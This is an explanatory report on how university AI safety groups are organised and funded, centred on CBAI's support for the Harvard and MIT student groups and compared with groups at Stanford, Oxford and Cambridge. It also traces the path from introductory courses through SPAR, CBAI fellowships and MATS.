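# The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and other university AI safety groups

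## What CBAI is and how it supports the Harvard and MIT groups

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It supports two student groups, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), and runs its own paid research fellowships. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin, Xander Davies and Alexandra Bates founded it at the end of 2022, when both groups were less than a year old.

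AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially systems more capable than today's. Alignment, which appears in the names of both CBAI and MAIA, is a technical part of the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intended. A university AI safety group is a campus organisation that introduces students to AI risk and helps some of them start research or policy work on it. This is usually called field-building, because it aims to increase the number and skill of people in the field rather than to do the research itself.

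Most students meet such a group through an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course for newcomers that is usually unpaid. AISST's technical version lasts eight weeks, and each small group meets for two hours a week over lunch or dinner, according to the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Participants, who should already know the basics of machine learning, read about forecasts of AI progress, how companies train language models, and why a good training procedure might still produce a model that behaves badly. AISST has typically had over a hundred applicants a semester and accepted around half. MAIA's course also lasts eight weeks but requires no background, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, and has about ten fellows meet with two facilitators. Neither group sets homework.

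### Why recruit students

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) justifies its focus on students mainly by how soon they can contribute. In its founding announcement, the four founders wrote that undergraduates and graduate students "can quickly start doing valuable work that mitigates these risks". The announcement is short and offers no evidence for this claim. The founders also argued that the Boston area had a fast-growing number of interested students and too few offices, advanced courses, research openings and jobs for them.

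Davies's reason was more personal. He had started the Harvard group after his machine learning research led him to arguments that more powerful AI might be dangerous. In March 2023, he told The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, that he wanted to create "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had".

The organisers deliberately presented alignment to other students as an interesting technical problem that was also important, and played down the ethical appeal. They advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. The Harvard founders acknowledged the risk that students drawn in by the technical problem might go on to build more powerful systems rather than safer ones.

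### The autumn of 2022

The Harvard group began in spring 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST). About 15 Harvard and MIT students met once a week to have dinner and read alignment papers, much of the time in silence. By December there were two organisations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment. The organisers' write-up of the term, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, is still the fullest account of how the groups worked in their first year.

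The introductory fellowship took most of their effort, which had not been the plan. Over 230 people applied, and the organisers enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote, or a little under half. The rest of the term looked like this:

- Two weekly fellowships on AI governance began with 15 participants and kept 14.
- A research programme paired 20 students with mentors.
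- Two retreats drew 85 different people, among them guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety research nonprofit Redwood Research.
- A reading group on the science of deep learning had around 8 active members at MIT.
- HAIST opened an office, where it held most of its meetings and a weekly social.

The organisers adapted the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, extending it from seven weekly meetings of an hour and a half to ten of two hours. Participants used the extra time to read the material in the room before discussing it, which the organisers found improved both comprehension and discussion. If a reading went badly in the sections that met early in the week, the organisers tried to replace it before the later sections met. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students.

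Over a dozen organisers each spent more than 10 hours a week on this work, and several worked on the groups almost full time. That adds up to more than 120 hours a week, the equivalent of at least three full-time jobs. The organisers warned that smaller groups would not have this capacity, and advised them to make one or two programmes very good before adding more.

The organisers were open about what went wrong, much of it at MIT, where dropout was significantly higher. They were still working out why, and suggested four possible causes: MAIA had no office, it started later in the term, fewer participants joined with friends, and MIT students might just dislike reading groups. They particularly emphasised the office. HAIST met in a fixed, professional-looking space with food and printed readings, while MAIA's meetings were scattered across MIT classrooms. This explanation is plausible, but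 all four conditions held at once and the organisers published no separate dropout figures for the two campuses, so it isn't possible to tell from that term how much of the gap an office would have closed.

Another mistake was letting the beginners' course crowd out activities for experienced members. At MIT, the advanced meetings did not start until late in the term. Many fellows' favourite part of the course was recent interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), but the course did not cover it until weeks seven and eight, after many other fellows had already left. Organisers also did not always know which of them was doing what.

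The research programme started only in late October, so most of its students did little research. In the discussion below the report, one organiser guessed that 6 to 10 projects were under way, each with one to three students, and thought most of the value was in learning to do research. The organiser advised a group without experienced mentors to teach machine learning skills instead, saying that a badly mentored project could put a student off the subject.

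### What CBAI supplies

CBAI announced itself on 2 December 2022, as the autumn term was ending. Its founders already had experience, since Davies led HAIST and Levin and Jeyapragasan had organised the two retreats. But CBAI was still advertising for its first full-time staff, so the autumn figures show what students and volunteers did without a professional team. They are good evidence of the workload CBAI was meant to take over, but don't measure what its staff add.

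CBAI describes itself as a fiscal sponsor of the Harvard and MIT teams in its profile on the funding site Manifund, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that is not itself a charity. Fiscal sponsorship takes several forms, and a third-party grant directory, Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program*, lists CBAI's as "Model A". According to a summary chart, *The Models*, a Model A project has no separate legal entity, so the sponsor takes on the liability, pays the project's bills directly, and generally employs any paid staff.

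In practice, when a foundation wants to pay for, say, a student retreat, it makes the grant to CBAI, and CBAI pays for the venue. For example, Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) lists an award to CBAI for the operating costs of AISST and MAIA, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. MAIA says it gets funding from Coefficient Giving, which is true in substance even where CBAI is the grantee.

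A sponsor also spares the students paperwork. It deals with the tax authorities and the financial reporting, and some sponsors also handle payroll and insurance, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). But a sponsor has to supervise its projects, because it can lose its tax-exempt status if it fails to do so and a project spends money on something non-charitable.

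CBAI also helps with day-to-day operations. In February 2026 it was recruiting an operations associate to work 20 to 25 hours a week supporting the student groups and its own research programmes. The associate would keep the office running, arrange workshops, retreats and speaker events, track expenses and update websites. Student organisers had been doing similar work between classes in 2022.

CBAI also provides workspace. Its Harvard Square office is open around the clock, and its research fellows share workspace with members of both student groups, according to CBAI's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. MAIA, which had planned to open an office in February 2023, now holds its term-time sections in an office that members can use day and night. MAIA could use its attendance records to find out whether dropout at MIT fell as a result.

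CBAI also helps with technical training outside term time. Its first project was a machine learning bootcamp in January 2023, modelled on an earlier one by Redwood Research. MAIA and CBAI jointly host the current version, called CAMBRIA. Participants need only Python and introductory linear algebra, and the goal is to teach them to reproduce the results of machine learning papers in code.

### What stays with the students

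Students run the groups. According to MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA*, MAIA has a seven-member executive board, including a director and a head of the introductory course, along with nine other organisers and a faculty advisor, the physicist Max Tegmark. The board decides case by case who becomes a member. Members with research experience lead the introductory groups at both universities. In 2022 the organisers chose the readings, the facilitators and the style of the advertising, and nothing suggests that CBAI has since taken over the teaching.

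It is less clear who sets the budgets or picks the paid staff. If the Model A label is right, CBAI has the final say on spending, because it is legally CBAI's. MAIA calls CBAI its "parent organization", which fits the legal position better than the history, since MAIA is older. MAIA is also a student group recognised by MIT, and it accepts independent researchers and students from other universities as members if they live near Boston. A "supported group" is one where students decide what to teach and whom to admit, and an outside nonprofit handles part of the money, premises or operations.

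### The groups and CBAI in 2026

Both groups have grown a good deal. The Crimson counted 35 HAIST members in March 2023. The AI Safety Student Team's *AISST Membership Application* later put membership at around 95, spread over Harvard College and several graduate schools, including law, business and government. MAIA reports a membership "in the hundreds", though the two groups may count members differently. Both normally expect applicants to have finished an introductory course or to have equivalent experience. Members get weekly research discussions, talks by visiting researchers and a desk.

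CBAI has been widening its scope. It planned to "quadruple our team" during 2026 and double the size of its fellowship cohort, according to a job advertisement, Gravityer's *Research Manager AI Safety*. The advertisement describes CBAI as a research organisation that produces original work and runs fellowships. Its summary of the work doesn't mention student groups, though this may only be a matter of emphasis, since CBAI was hiring a research manager. The *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, which CBAI and the research nonprofit FAR.AI scheduled for 28 September 2026, had a similar focus on research. It was intended for faculty, postdoctoral researchers, PhD students and advanced early-career scholars. Jeyapragasan stayed with CBAI for some years. *News*, from Columbia University's AI safety group CAIAC, still gives CBAI as his affiliation in a list of speakers at an August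 2025 gathering of student groups.

The 2022 retreats have turned into joint workshops that AISST and MAIA hold every semester, usually over a weekend away from campus. CAIAC's members went to one in Essex, Massachusetts, in April 2025, along with students from Boston University and Georgia Tech. They heard from two professors and from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models.

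Edward Friedman, a first-year student at Carnegie Mellon University who helps run its safety group, attended the spring 2026 workshop and published his notes. The title of Friedman (2026), in *Are we cooked?*, has "HSSIT" for the Harvard group, apparently a slip, since the text has AISST. The group calls itself the AI Safety Student Team in *Our Mission*. Elsewhere at Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center's *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025) and the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* use the same name. HAIST remains mainly in the group's web and email addresses.

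Friedman also misdates the workshop, which he says started on Friday 28 March 2026. That day was a Saturday. The list of posts on his home page dates his account to 2 April 2026, so the workshop most likely ran from Friday 27 to Sunday 29 March.

Friedman's notes are more interesting as an account of how such a weekend affects a student. In 2022 the organisers had judged their retreats "unusually impactful" because several participants at each one said they were now much more likely to go into alignment or a related field. These were statements of intent, made just after a weekend among enthusiasts. Friedman arrived sceptical that AI would transform the world within five years and suspicious of the companies that build it. On the second day he talked from ten in the morning until five the next morning, and he argued on the bus home. He came away thinking that there were real reasons to expect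 AI to automate research soon, and that working at a company like OpenAI might not be wrong in itself. He also reported feeling oddly alone for days afterwards, and others who had been to such workshops told him they knew the feeling. Several people had pressed him on whether an academic career would have enough impact, but he still planned to go to graduate school.

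## How the groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge (UK) are organised

At Harvard and MIT, students run the groups and a separate nonprofit manages much of the money and office space. The groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge (UK) divide the work differently. Stanford's split off from another student club and found a sponsor inside the university. Oxford's has a programme manager on its committee, and full-time staff run the main programmes at Cambridge's.

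### Stanford AI Alignment

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) came out of Stanford Effective Altruism, the campus club of a movement that seeks ways for people to do the most good with their money and careers. CBAI also has roots in that club. CBAI co-founder Kuhan Jeyapragasan and other club members founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university programme on threats to human survival, before he moved on to Harvard and MIT, according to Stanford EA's *Meet the Team*. He now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech.

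By early 2022 the club was running more and more AI events, including retreats, a reading group and talks at its Monday dinners. Emails advertising an AI speaker drew students the organisers had never met, some of whom had heard of the club's introductory course on effective altruism and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some people felt that the club had become just about AI. In spring 2022 the organisers moved the AI work into a separate group. Gabriel Mukobi, who wrote its founding plan, argued that alignment work doesn't require an effective altruist outlook and that the club was putting off students who would be good at it. He took much of the plan from Xander Davies at Harvard and Michael Chen at Georgia Tech, so the early Stanford and Harvard groups were not independent experiments.

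Mukobi drew the plan as a tree with four parts:

- Soil, or wide outreach. SAIA would email large student lists and ask professors for a few minutes at the start of lectures. Anyone who came to the first session would get free food, free books and a short talk. This had to happen early in the term, before students filled their timetables.
- Roots, or reading groups. Newcomers would take a standard course on alignment or AI governance. Mukobi expected many to discover that the work wasn't for them, and didn't mind. To keep the others, he planned reminders a day or two before each meeting and a shared spreadsheet where everyone posted a question about the readings.
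- Trunk, or support for core members. Students who finished the course and still seemed promising would get regular one-to-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions and invitations to retreats, with the aim of getting each of them a job in the field.
- Branches, or a professional network. Former members would return as mentors and speakers and pass on job openings.

The plan assumes that the field is short of talent and that many able students stay out of it only because they have never come across it. To the objection that alignment needs a few exceptional people more than many good ones, Mukobi answered that a group that reaches more students also reaches more exceptional ones, as long as they wouldn't all have found the field by themselves. He and the Harvard founders also worried that some recruits would go on to build more powerful systems. Mukobi argued that the field would still gain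 even if half of them did, because so many people already work on AI capabilities that one more makes little difference. This argument fits poorly with his first answer, because the plan was meant to find exceptional people, who might make more difference to capabilities research than the average researcher.

Mukobi also estimated how many organisers this would take. In a ten-hour week, one organiser could lead two reading groups of eight students (four hours), hold five half-hour one-to-ones (two and a half hours) and put on one event (three and a half hours). That supports 16 reading-group members and 5 core members, so four organisers could support 64 and 20. The estimate includes no time for recruiting or paperwork, though Mukobi expected most of the critical work to fall before term. Four organisers would also put on four events a week. If they held only one, they would free ten and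 a half hours, enough for 21 more one-to-ones.

A rough comparison with Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022 suggests that Mukobi's estimate is a little optimistic. At his rate, the dozen or more organisers there could have covered at least 192 reading-group places. They filled about 130 in the introductory course, but also had several other programmes to run. Mukobi advised newer communities against trying the plan unless they had an established effective altruism group or at least four part-time organisers.

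In June 2023 Mukobi added a note that the first year had gone well but that SAIA had "diverged significantly" from some of the plans. He didn't list the changes, but one was a student-led seminar for course credit, which the plan had not mentioned. By July, 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussions, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

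Mukobi had hoped to attach SAIA to an established Stanford body and benefit from its reputation, and the Existential Risks Initiative became its sponsor. He had planned to avoid targeted outreach to AI professors who didn't share the group's concerns. Paul Edwards, who launched the initiative with the epidemiologist Steve Luby, saw a drawback to this kind of distance from academics. He told the newspaper that in the online forums where the movement discusses its work, "the academic world is being cut out". He also said that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach an alignment course as an ordinary class in Stanford's computer science department.

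It is harder to establish how SAIA is run in 2026. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory updated on 30 March 2026, lists it as "active" and the Harvard, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge groups as "very active". This coarse grade doesn't show who does the work. Stanford AI Alignment says its mission is to speed students into AI safety careers, build a community and do research, which is close to the 2022 aims.

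Stanford itself offers students paid research experience. In summer 2026 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative planned to fund ten-week, full-time projects, each with a mentor, for undergraduates and master's students. CBAI's research fellowships are similar, but the Stanford programme also covers existential risks other than AI.

### Oxford AI Safety Initiative

The Oxford group also began as part of a larger society, in this case an AI society called OxAI. In summer 2024 OxAI's safety and governance team left to form the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). According to OAISI's *About Us*, the team thought Oxford needed an organisation specifically for AI safety, and that many capable people there hadn't yet come across the subject. OAISI works on governance and technical questions. Its introductory work is mainly for Oxford students, but it also tries to help researchers already in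 the field.

In its first year, OAISI was a student committee. Its president, Rohan Selva-Radov, was a second-year undergraduate, and its co-founder Nick Marsh, by then an advisor, was on leave from his degree to work at the AI Futures Project, as OAISI's *Current members* shows. The president is still a student, but for 2025–26 the committee gained a programme manager, Juliana Eberschlag, who had studied philosophy at Queen's University in Canada. She handles operations, community building and programme design, and is the default contact for newcomers.

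Eberschlag does some of the same work that CBAI's operations staff do for Harvard and MIT, but she sits on the group's own committee and also helps design the programmes. Her role looks like a staff job, though it is unclear who employs her or on what terms.

OAISI's activities cater for people at quite different levels. On Mondays, researchers discuss new technical work over dinner. On Thursday evenings in term, in the computer science department, anyone can join a group project, and OAISI supplies pizza and project ideas. It has also run:

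- an introductory AI Safety Fellowship
- a Strategy Fellowship on how the field should set its priorities
- a reading group on AI control
- ARBOx, a machine learning bootcamp whose second edition was scheduled for 30 June to 11 July 2025.

OAISI's links to effective altruism seem more personal than organisational. James Lester, president in 2025–26, became concerned about AI through the effective altruism community while studying at Cambridge, and his OAISI profile includes an invitation for people with that background to get in touch.

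### Cambridge AI Safety Hub and its neighbours

The Cambridge arrangement has more parts. Meridian is an organisation with a shared office in the city centre. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) works from there and runs courses, events and MARS, a programme that pairs students with experienced researchers. The ERA fellowship, also in Cambridge, appears to be separate.

When advertising for a colleague in early 2025, Harrison, then a co-director of CAISH, explained that staff work for CAISH but are legally employed by Meridian Impact CIC. (A CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for companies that must serve a public purpose.) Meridian also provides operational support. CAISH had the equivalent of two full-time staff and wanted a third (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*). That July it was hiring again, for a technical programme manager at £50,000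 to £56,000 a year who would help run MARS and a programme for visiting researchers (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025).

Meridian also employs its own staff. In mid-2025 it was managing about £4 million from government bodies, research councils and philanthropists, and was seeking a finance director whose duties would include fiscal sponsorship, according to its job listing, *Director of Finance & Operations*. In that respect it resembles CBAI. Open Philanthropy funded Meridian and CAISH separately. Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024) lists a three-year grant for salaries, the office and events, and Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* lists funding for similar expenses at CAISH.

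ERA offers a fully funded ten-week fellowship, which in 2026 ran from 6 July to 11 September, according to ERA's *Summer 2026 Fellowship*. The activities listed in the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's (CAISH's) entry at the Cambridge Students' Union include MARS, a six-week "Fast-Track" course and paper discussions with guest researchers, but not ERA. It is unclear who employs ERA's organisers, but people do move between the two groups. Zach Liu ran CAISH's student committee for a couple of years before becoming a 2026 ERA fellow, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. Lester of OAISI was a fellow in 2024, and ERA's *Our Fellows* includes a co-leader of MAIA and the policy research lead of AISST.

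Liu's role shows that CAISH has student organisers as well as staff. But its staff have far more say over the group than CBAI's staff seem to have over the Harvard and MIT groups. Harrison promised the new colleague "high autonomy" over CAISH's priorities and programmes, and said the staff help decide which researchers become mentors. Harrison thinks that helping to choose mentors often shapes the field more than doing research oneself.

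CAISH also recruits professionals and people from outside the university. In April 2025, CAISH and Meridian held a one-week programme to help researchers turn ideas into fundable proposals. It was for people who had finished a training programme and didn't know how to start full-time research.

### The groups side by side

The table uses the latest information available for each group, which for Stanford is mostly from 2023.

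| | CBAI, with AISST and MAIA | Stanford (SAIA) | Oxford (OAISI) | Cambridge, UK (CAISH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit; fiscal sponsor of both student groups | Unknown | Independent organisation; legal form unknown | Operates under Meridian, whose CIC employs the staff |
| Paid staff | Yes, at CBAI | Unknown | Programme manager; terms unknown | Yes; two full-time equivalents in early 2025 |
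| Premises | Harvard Square office; MAIA also has an office | Unknown | Own office unknown; project evenings in a university department | Meridian's office |
| Main programmes | Introductory courses, workshops, bootcamp, paid research fellowships | Discussion courses and a for-credit seminar in 2022–23 | Roundtables, project evenings, fellowships, bootcamp | Courses, MARS, paper discussions, visiting researchers |
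| Audience | Mainly Harvard and MIT students; research fellowships reach further | Stanford students | Mainly Oxford students, plus researchers | Cambridge students, professionals and outside researchers |
| Effective altruism | One founder came from Stanford's club | Split from Stanford's club in 2022 | Personal links; formal tie unknown | Formal tie unknown |
| University | MIT recognises MAIA | University initiative was its sponsor in 2023 | Uses university space | Students' Union lists it |

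CAISH's staff can keep a programme going when student organisers graduate, and can run it for people who aren't students, but students decide less as a result. A group led by students can still be large. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace. But CBAI helps MAIA with operations, so we can't tell from its size what students would manage alone. Stanford would be a more useful comparison if its current staffing were known.

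### One organisation for many campuses

Groups with no organisation like CBAI or Meridian nearby can get remote support. For some years Open Philanthropy paid organisers directly. In 2023 its university fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses, the Anchorage Daily News reported. In July 2025 it handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024. Open Philanthropy said it valued the groups as highly as ever, but that organisers needed more active support, which Kairos was better placed to give.

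Kairos supports student groups through the Pathfinder Fellowship. The fellowship pairs each student organiser with an experienced one, who helps plan the group's activities and deal with problems, and it pays for things like speaker events, computing and food. It also offers graduate students stipends for the time they spend organising. If the group has no legal entity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative acts as fiscal sponsor. Organisers then get a card with a spending limit instead of a transfer to their own bank account, which simplifies their taxes, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Effective altruism groups have to apply elsewhere.

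Kairos reaches far more campuses per employee than CBAI or CAISH does. In autumn 2025 it had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. In January 2026 it had three staff, or one for every 17 of those universities, and they were also running SPAR, a remote research programme with over 300 participants. Kairos can support this many campuses with so few staff because the mentors and the fiscal sponsor do much of the work. But remote mentors can't provide an office or dinner for a reading group, and the Harvard and MIT organisers thought both mattered. Groups can combine the two kinds of support, and an Oxford organiser took part in Pathfinder's predecessor.

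Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million and was hiring for ten roles. To give groups more local help, it wants to fund regional organisers who each look after several of them. It also wants to start new groups at leading universities. Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students who could start a group and offers to take on some of their early organising work. The initiative's leaders counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

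Their list of priority universities includes New York University, although the Anchorage Daily News named it in 2023 as a campus with a group, so that group has probably lapsed. The list also includes Northeastern University and Boston College, so CBAI's presence in the area evidently hasn't been enough to produce a lasting group at every university nearby.

### How organisers exchange methods

Organisers also learn directly from each other, notably at a series of workshops called OASIS. *AI Safety University Organizing* describes one round, which began in June with an online meeting of 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities. They had considered writing a joint guide but worried that people would repeat each other's opinions, so they asked 11 groups to write about two pages each on their own experience, and seven did. In August, about 15 organisers at OASIS 3.0 voted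 on 21 claims drawn largely from those documents, then discussed eight of them, favouring the contentious ones.

Having groups write separately before they met was a sensible precaution, but a limited one, because groups had been copying each other since the start, as Stanford did with Harvard. The organisers called the results "rough early guesses". They disagreed, for example, about whether AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from effective altruism groups. Some feared that each kind of group would put off the other's potential members, while others valued the shared motivation, especially where the same students ran both. One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events and otherwise let the two communities develop separately.

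CBAI has also played this central role. In 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $78,000 for it to hold a multi-day workshop for university organisers, so some of its work has served groups well beyond Harvard and MIT. Groups also publish advice for one another. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) followed an unusually strong year for the group. One of its main recommendations is to look deliberately for promising students during the introductory course and invest heavily in them, which is close to what Mukobi had planned for Stanford four years earlier.

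## How students move from courses to groups to research programmes

The usual route into AI safety research has four stages: an introductory course, a student group, a part-time research project and a full-time research programme. An MIT student who heard about the field in September 2025 and wanted to complete all four as fast as possible could take MAIA's eight-week course that autumn and apply to join the group. They then had to apply by 14 January to SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months. SPAR is part-time and remote, so the student could fit it around classes. CBAI's nine-week summer fellowship began on 8 June, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. The next step was MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a larger full-time fellowship with offices in Berkeley and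 London.

Applications for one programme can close before the student has finished the previous one. The listing *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* gives 12 April as CBAI's closing date. SPAR ran until 16 May, so the student could describe the SPAR project in the application but probably not its results. MATS closed applications for its autumn term on 7 June, the day before CBAI's fellowship began. The CBAI project could therefore only help with an application for MATS's winter term. That term starts in January 2027, 16 months after the student's first reading group.

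Many people take a shorter route. Kairos, which runs SPAR, identified about 80 people who had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and says many of them had attended no other organisation's. It used to estimate that its most promising participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR, needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. Kairos thinks the main reason for the change is a stronger sense of urgency, which leads some students to drop out of university. Because they cover only this top group, the estimates are a poor guide to how long an ordinary participant takes.

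### BlueDot's courses and the campus versions

Many campus courses derive from Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit, later ran courses based on it under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. By 2024, most of the organisers who pooled advice around the OASIS workshop thought BlueDot's alignment and governance curricula were a strong base for their own.

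One reason is that writing a good curriculum is hard. The Harvard and MIT organisers thought anything they wrote from scratch would have been significantly worse, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. Another is that BlueDot Impact gives its materials away. Its *Running versions of our courses 2026* lets student groups copy the reading lists, exercises and discussion documents without asking, provided they credit BlueDot, market the course under their own name and don't issue BlueDot certificates. BlueDot asks organisers to report how many people finished and whether any stood out, so it can point them to later opportunities. It will also consider paying for a venue, snacks or a stipend if participants are unusually strong.

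HAIST's main change in 2022 was to hold more and longer meetings, with the reading done in the room, which nearly doubled the total meeting time from 10.5 hours to 20. The organisers saw no sign of fatigue, a common objection to longer meetings, perhaps because participants alternated between reading and talking. The organisers sometimes gave different sections different readings to see which worked better. Their next draft of the course had nine weeks, and AISST's current course has eight.

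Other organisers came to favour reading during the meeting, and those at OASIS backed it by 9 votes to 2. They argued that many participants don't read thoroughly at home. At the University of Buenos Aires, however, organisers found that most participants did the reading beforehand but almost nobody did the exercises, so they started each session by splitting the group according to who had done the work.

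Organisers agreed less about the content. The OASIS organisers split 6.5 to 6 on whether groups should leave BlueDot's curriculum mostly alone, and voted 7 to 2.5 against the claim that even introductory courses should include hands-on work such as coding. In 2022, however, an organiser at the University of Southern California combined Ngo's curriculum with a more practical one, ML Safety Scholars. Students seemed to prefer the coding assignments to Ngo's readings, but the readings made a better case that advanced AI could threaten human survival this century.

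BlueDot Impact now offers four free courses of its own: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Most people start with AGI Strategy. Each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. BlueDot Impact says part-time participants do two or three hours of reading, then meet online in groups of about eight for a two-hour discussion.

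A student with a campus group nearby may not need BlueDot's courses. Gergo, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who come to a local group through a friend will forgive a less polished course, while an experienced professional is better off with BlueDot's than with one run by students or recent graduates. The choice may hardly matter for entry to the next stage. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, lists both kinds of course, as well as attending a local group's events, as examples of suitable first steps.

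BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", and that it has over 10,000 alumni. Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), objects that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many people the percentage covers or explain its method. The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 alumni is 2,500, but BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project* puts the number of alumni now working on making AI go well in the hundreds. The mismatch may arise because the 25% covers only recent graduates or includes jobs outside the field.

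The count for the 2022 alignment course is better because its organisers looked up all 342 people they had admitted. They found 123 (36%) working roughly full-time on AI safety in 2024, compared with 18 at the start of the course. But of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in it.

### What membership and a first project add

Every organiser who voted at OASIS agreed that groups should be selective about members, offer them exclusive events and remove people who become inactive. On whom to let into courses and projects, they preferred motivation to existing skill by 9 votes to 3. (Their written guide nevertheless lists selecting for talent as a tentative lesson, so its headings aren't always a good guide to what the organisers thought.)

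Research programmes look much harder at skill. A keen student who has finished a reading course and joined a group still has little to show a mentor, and a first project can help. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned May 2026 analysis of application data from five MATS cohorts, found that references from AI safety organisations carried more weight in selection than other types of reference. A SPAR or MARS mentor who works at such an organisation could supply one of these references.

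SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, but getting one is difficult. SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the acceptance rates for autumn 2025:

- 13% for people who applied to one or two projects
- 20% for three to five
- 33% for six to ten.

In an earlier SPAR round, the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, so a student who avoids famous mentors may have much better odds. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, that is about one place for every twelve applicants, though Kairos says many of the extra applications were weaker.

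MARS, the programme run from Cambridge, is smaller and partly in person. The 2025 round began with a week in Cambridge and continued remotely until late September, at 8 to 15 or more hours a week, according to Harrison. Earlier participants had published at machine learning conferences including NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2026 round, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub promised more than 20 projects and moved the opening week to Oxford. BlueDot's project sprint takes less time than either, at 30 hours with a weekly mentor meeting. BlueDot gives priority to people who have taken its technical course.

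Rejection at this stage is weak evidence about ability. The MATS analysis found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors only rated people MATS had admitted, which makes these correlations look weaker than they would among all applicants. Still, the analysis supports SPAR's advice that the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small, and that people should try again.

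### CBAI's research fellowship and MATS

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) ran its first research fellowship in summer 2025. It offered up to 15 people $8,000 for two months, plus housing, meals and a mentor. Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 for the fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship*.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) recruited mentors for its spring 2026 fellowship from institutions including Harvard, MIT, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Each mentor gives a fellow one or two hours a week. CBAI also employs two research managers to support the fellows, one for technical projects and one for governance. Applicants fill in a form, may have to complete a test for the mentor, and interview with both CBAI and the mentor.

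Although CBAI developed around student groups, its fellowship isn't only for students. *Research Fellow (Spring 2026)* invites applications from undergraduates, postdocs and early-career professionals. The spring fellowship ran full-time from 2 February to 10 April, during the university term, so an undergraduate would probably have had to take time off. CBAI doesn't sponsor visas, which rules out most applicants from abroad, whereas MATS covers a J-1 visa where needed.

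The table compares recent terms. Both programmes also provide housing and meals.

| | CBAI, spring 2026 | CBAI, summer 2026 | MATS, summer 2026 | MATS, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | 12 weeks | About 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $19,200 |
| Stipend per week | $800 | $1,110 | $1,250 | $1,600 |
| Computing budget | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 | $12,000 | Up to $24,000, or $48,000 on technical tracks |
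| Fellows | Up to 15 | 30, according to AI Safety Tracker | 120 | Unknown |
| Acceptance rate | Unknown | Unknown | About 5% | Unknown |

According to the selection analysis, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and 120 received offers, an acceptance rate of about 5%. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that cohort as its largest so far, with 100 mentors. MATS has announced a stipend of $6,400 a month for winter 2027, 28% higher than the summer's.

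The bigger difference may be in the extensions fellows get afterwards. According to MATS, over 80% of its fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month. About half of CBAI's first cohort got extensions, which lasted one to four months. A new researcher who needs a year to finish a substantial paper has a much better chance of doing so at MATS.
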